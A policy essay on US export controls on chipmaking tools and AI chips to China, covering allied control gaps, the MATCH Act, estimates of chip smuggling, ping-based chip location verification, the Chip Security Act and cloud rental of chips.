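- Neither country would have an equivalent of BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The EU has no such power outside sanctions law, and Japan's list covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.
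- Neither would restrict supplies for making chipmaking tools in China.

The last gap matters a great deal for lithography, because Chinese machines depend on Japanese parts. Allied end-use rules, which control otherwise unrestricted goods based on their purpose, mostly cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses, so they don't apply to an ordinary Chinese chip factory. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan also hadn't adopted a presumption of denial.

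Firms can also get around a simple list by moving production abroad. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved some production to subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, which would have covered those subsidiaries.

CSIS attributes the weakness only partly to missing legal powers. Both governments used existing laws, so they could have acted earlier if they had wanted to or if Washington had persuaded them sooner.

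### How the machines still get in

Chinese companies spent about $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, or 39 per cent of the toolmakers' revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Much of this trade was legal because export rules barred only particular Chinese companies from buying advanced DUV machines. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. The share of each toolmaker's revenue that came from Chinese state-owned enterprises more than doubled from 2022 to 2024.

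Japan sells China even more chipmaking tools than the Netherlands does. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts China's imports from 2020 to 2025 at more than $42 billion from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands. As the title suggests, American tools also reach China through third countries, so direct US exports understate what Chinese factories get from American companies.

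These purchases have left China with an estimated 343 immersion machines, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre processors, according to Shilov (2026) in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. The total is more than two and a half years of ASML's usual output. A ban only on new sales would not stop China from using these machines, though they still need spare parts and servicing.

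### The MATCH Act

Congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026 with Democratic and Republican cosponsors, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The bill would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China. It would also write into law restrictions on five Chinese chip companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC), according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The restrictions would extend to servicing the machines these companies already have.

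Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their tools through a foreign direct product rule, although a national security waiver could extend the negotiations. BIS did something similar in December 2024, when it claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made tools containing any chip of American origin. BIS includes chips made with American machines in that category, so CSIS thinks the definition covers practically every chip in the world. The rule exempted the Netherlands and Japan, and South Korea could hope for an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

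The MATCH Act would write this kind of agency decision into law, so a president could not easily trade it away in talks with Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the result would be almost impossible to change.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and its supporters later attached it to the annual defence bill. But in December, Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

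Feldgoise has written little about how Washington should deal with its allies. Dohmen, not Feldgoise, commented on the bill for *The Washington Post*, according to CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026). The arguments for and against pressing the allies therefore come from other people, though Feldgoise's and Dohmen's data are relevant to them.

### Would alignment help Chinese toolmakers?

McGuire (2025), who favours tighter chip controls, also wants tighter controls on chipmaking tools. In testimony to Congress in November 2025, he argued that allied machines, components and servicing improve Chinese chipmaking and shift sales away from American firms. He called for restrictions covering all of China, because new companies appear faster than regulators can list them. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of FDD, likewise blames gaps in Dutch and Japanese controls for the hundreds of DUV machines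 in China.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". That is too strong, because China has 343 immersion machines. The ban on servicing would probably hurt SMIC sooner than the ban on sales would, though Chinese factories are already preparing for it with third-party engineers and grey-market parts.

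The objection, familiar from the 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, is that each tightening of the controls sends customers to Chinese toolmakers. In 2025 Dohmen and Feldgoise wrote that the controls had "almost certainly" contributed to demand for Chinese tools. Their most suggestive figure is China's share of polishing tools, which jumped from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, the first full year of the controls. But one company, Hwatsing, accounts for nearly all of it, and polishing is less complex than most other chipmaking steps. An essay in *American Affairs* (2026) declares that the era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking tools "has arrived", which is premature at least for lithography.

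On the other side, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* agrees with FDD that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. Chinese factories adding capacity must now buy at least half their equipment domestically, and allied companies are losing business even where they can still sell. TrendForce cites a drop of nearly 20 per cent in Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai's combined sales in China of tools for forming circuits on wafers. Staying out of the American controls now protects that revenue less well than it might have in 2023.

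The answer probably differs by tool. If Japan stopped selling etching machines, NAURA and its Chinese rival AMEC could take many of the orders, because each had about 5 per cent of the world market in 2024. If ASML stopped selling immersion machines, no Chinese company could fill more than a few of its orders for years. A lithography ban would guarantee customers for the new Chinese machine, but money can't quickly replace the missing Japanese parts. That favours strict allied controls on lithography machines and their components, but makes the case for extending them to simpler tools much weaker.

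### Pressure or persuasion

Restrictions work only if countries act together, and no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) considers this a coordination problem that persists even among allies who share Washington's worries. A credible American threat could solve it by getting them all to act at once. Persuasion took almost a year in 2023 and produced weaker rules, which is another reason not to rely on it.

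The Dutch government objects to the threat itself. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, as quoted by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *Roundup* (2026). He also argued that the bill would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Germany has its own stake, since Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML.

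Some of this is commercial interest, and Šefčovič's claim that there is "no leakage" from European controls doesn't address the American complaint, which is mostly about legal sales. But Washington needs these governments' willing cooperation as well as a change in the law. A foreign direct product rule covers goods, including spare parts, but it is much harder to use against a Dutch engineer repairing a Dutch machine in Shanghai. Dutch officials would have to be willing to stop him.

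The deadline also has a drawback, because announcing a 150-day wait would prompt Chinese buyers to rush their purchases as they did in 2023. At its usual rate of 130 immersion machines a year, ASML could deliver at most about 53 in that time, and surely only some of them would go to Chinese buyers. Even ten would be twice as many as China plans to build for itself this year.

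## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies can use American AI chips without a licence by buying smuggled ones, which breaks US law, or by renting time on them in a foreign data centre, which US law mostly allowed until November 2026. In January 2024 Feldgoise and Dohmen were the contacts for a CSET submission advising BIS not to restrict rentals. Feldgoise's 2026 report with Dohmen and Miller covers smuggling.

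### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate, putting the total through 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and nearly 190 times the 3,500 chips in the *Foreign Affairs* example. The estimated number of actual chips is lower, at about 466,000, because many were newer and faster than the H100.

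Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up every alleged diversion it could find in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. It reduced that figure because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the figure up to account for undetected cases, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the total. This gave a median of 530,000.

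The detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. Using Epoch AI's figures, the total would be roughly 265,000 if 50 per cent is hidden and 1.3 million if 90 per cent is.

The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists counted between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales per seller, which ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

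The combined range looks a little too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000), because averaging two uncertain figures cancels out some of the extremes. That is reasonable if the estimates' errors are independent, but both estimates probably include some of the same cases.

Epoch AI compared its results with earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk, all in H100-equivalents:

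| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS.

Customs data are a better check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest US indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large on one route is consistent with a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands.

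Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged volume. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could later locate only about 86,000. If these allegations are broadly right, FDD's description of smuggling as small, irregular batches is out of date. Large cases may be over-represented because they are easier to detect. Even so, a buyer with tens of thousands of matching chips could build a serious training cluster.

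### Timing a chip's reply

BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Feldgoise thinks it could never stop all smuggling this way and should aim to break up the large rings. BIS is also short of staff. In April 2026 he commented for a Bloomberg article on the shortage and on licensing bottlenecks at the agency, according to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). The article was about delays to lawful exports, but BIS also has to pursue smugglers.

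That shortage is one reason for the interest in location verification, which means checking after export that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. In *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification passed all four tests. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

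A ping check times how long a chip takes to answer a query from a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a built-in cryptographic key, so another computer cannot easily answer in its place. Suppose a company reports that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore receives the reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

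The check gives only a maximum distance. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A round trip over that distance takes only a third of a millisecond, so small delays can hide the difference between neighbouring data centres, though they hardly matter for telling Malaysia from China.

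Other limits are more serious. Well-resourced adversaries might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, and the check cannot show who is using it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the check also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that never responds could have been smuggled, but it could also be broken or waiting to be installed.

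Inspectors can settle such cases, but sending them everywhere costs too much. In a companion analysis, Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more per dollar than ping checks in any scenario. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a few inspections. IAPS likewise suggests using ping checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

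IAPS's cost estimates help explain the result. The necessary software update might cost less than $1 million, and the trusted servers would number between 100 and 500 at about $25,000 a year each, as reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That makes $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the higher figure would buy about 700 H100-equivalents, so the system would not have to catch many smuggled chips to be worth its running costs. (The estimate leaves out the investigators who would follow up the alerts.)

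Feldgoise expects such checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he says it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. A simulation can estimate how many chips a method would detect under given assumptions, but not how smugglers will respond or whether BIS will have enough staff to act on what it learns.

### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

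The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The bill leaves the choice of method open, as long as the techniques are "feasible and appropriate". Feldgoise and his coauthors similarly recommend that BIS initially accept any method that passes their four tests.

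Nvidia resisted. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he told senators this month that he had probably learned of possible smuggling around that year. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia issued a statement opposing "kill switches" and backdoors in processors. Transformer notes that ping checks need neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

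Nvidia's commercial worry is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may not want chips that report their location to an American company, however the reporting works. Some might want to switch to Huawei, but its output is so much smaller than Nvidia's that few could do so soon.

The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so it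 is hard to argue that the checks are infeasible.

A better objection is timing, since the bill allows 180 days and major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. IAPS thinks a software update could be ready in as little as six months because the chips already contain the necessary keys. But Nvidia says the signed reports behind its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors. That would leave out the older H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI thinks made up about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024.

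On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refuse. A legal requirement would be harder for Nvidia to relax once the scandal fades.

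In November Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that doing so prevents proper debate about a measure designed to fix the side effects of earlier controls.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS regarded renting out a chip as a service rather than an export of goods, software or technology. It also treated the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter of anything that crossed a border. BIS's usual controls on products, uses and buyers therefore did not apply to the cloud company's service.

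The exception was the "US persons" controls, which in 2024 covered support for weapons of mass destruction, advanced chip production in China and the tools used in that production. BIS could have added cloud access for Chinese customers to that list. But the rule would not have covered a foreign cloud company if no Americans were involved in the sale, and even an American company would have broken it only if it knew whom or what it was supporting.

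In posts from 2023, CSET described two ways BIS could use this power. It could stop everyone in China from renting restricted chips, or stop listed companies and military users from renting any chip. Either way, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really were.

### The advice of January 2024

When BIS asked for comments on the problem, CSET (2024) recommended neither option. Its first reason was that the headquarters rule had already stopped Chinese cloud companies from buying restricted chips for their foreign data centres. It considered those data centres the most worrying route because Chinese customers would be more comfortable putting their data with a Chinese company than with an American one.

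CSET also thought few Chinese developers were renting from anyone else. Public evidence of such rentals was limited. China's data security law required official reviews before companies could send certain data abroad, and the military and its suppliers would probably avoid foreign clouds for fear of spying.

A restriction would still have had drawbacks. No other country had a similar control, and American allies would have had to overhaul their laws to adopt one. Foreign cloud companies could take the business and keep Americans off their China sales teams. Yotta, an Indian company, had already ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. Chinese chip designers would probably gain customers. The US government would also lose a source of information about Chinese AI, since American cloud companies can see how much computing power their customers use. CSET suggested that requiring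 these companies to report that use could help policymakers.

These arguments are slightly in tension. If hardly anyone in China was renting computing power, cutting off access would have done little to help Chinese chip designers or reduce what Washington could see. CSET acknowledged that both the drawbacks and the benefits would be small at first. It also predicted that Chinese demand could grow if the chips available outside China became even more advanced than those inside it, because training abroad would become much cheaper and faster.

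BIS had also asked about monitoring the development of powerful AI models on rented chips by customers from any country. CSET thought a threshold based on the amount of computing was the best available trigger, though developers could split a job between several cloud companies to stay below it. CSET suggested that BIS begin by requiring only notification.

### Renting on a large scale

The gap between Chinese and American chips widened, and by 2026 renting computing power was no longer a minor problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for Chinese organisations that could not buy the restricted chips.

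Megaspeed shows how large a single arrangement could become. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the company had no customers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. The 86,000 processors that Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres would equal about 190,000 H100-equivalents if they were the same mix as the missing ones, or about a fifth of what Huawei will produce in 2026. For comparison, CSET had offered Yotta's 16,000 chips as an example of a substantial cluster. It is unclear how much of Megaspeed's computing power Alibaba used.

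Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented computing power, so adding up smuggled, legal and Chinese-made chips understates how much computing Chinese developers can use.

The Megaspeed case also weakens CSET's first reason. Suppliers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was a Singapore company on paper. McGuire suspects that it was a Chinese shell company, though investigators have yet to establish that. If he is right, the headquarters rule failed to do what CSET expected, because it depended on a fact that a company can change by filing documents.

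CSET's point about visibility is also weaker now, because a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia has much less reason than an American cloud company to tell Washington how much computing a Chinese customer uses. Its point about the military has held up better. Nothing about Alibaba's arrangement suggests that Chinese weapons designers rent chips abroad, and if they don't, closing the gap mainly affects commercial developers. McGuire would still have reason to close it, because he wants to preserve America's overall lead, but anyone who sees the controls as a purely military measure would not have enough reason to.

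For Washington, renting also has an advantage over smuggling. A rented chip stays outside China, so a government or cloud company can cut off the customer later, which they can't do once a chip has been smuggled in.

### How the November 2026 rule reaches foreign clouds

The November 2026 rule on chips for data centres with Chinese customers avoids the weakness of the "US persons" controls because it applies to the chips being shipped to the data centre. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for exports and reexports. A cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia may employ no Americans, but it still needs American-designed chips, which US law covers even outside the United States.

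That largely answers CSET's objection that foreign companies would take over the business. The control can work without allied governments passing their own cloud rules, at least while no other country makes comparable chips in large numbers. The objection that the control would help Chinese chip designers remains. Developers who lose their rented chips will want more from Huawei, but Huawei's memory supply limits how many it can make. So for the next few years, the lost access will probably hurt the developers more than their orders help Huawei.

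BIS issued the measure as an interim rule, which a later administration could withdraw. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide a more lasting basis by extending export control law to remote use of restricted technology. Nvidia supports putting the new rules into law and plans to apply them worldwide, according to Voltgrid News.

Enforcement will be difficult because, as CSET pointed out in 2024, Chinese customers may hide their location or identity. Ping checks can confirm that a processor is still in Johor, but BIS will have to rely on the cloud company's records to learn who rents it.
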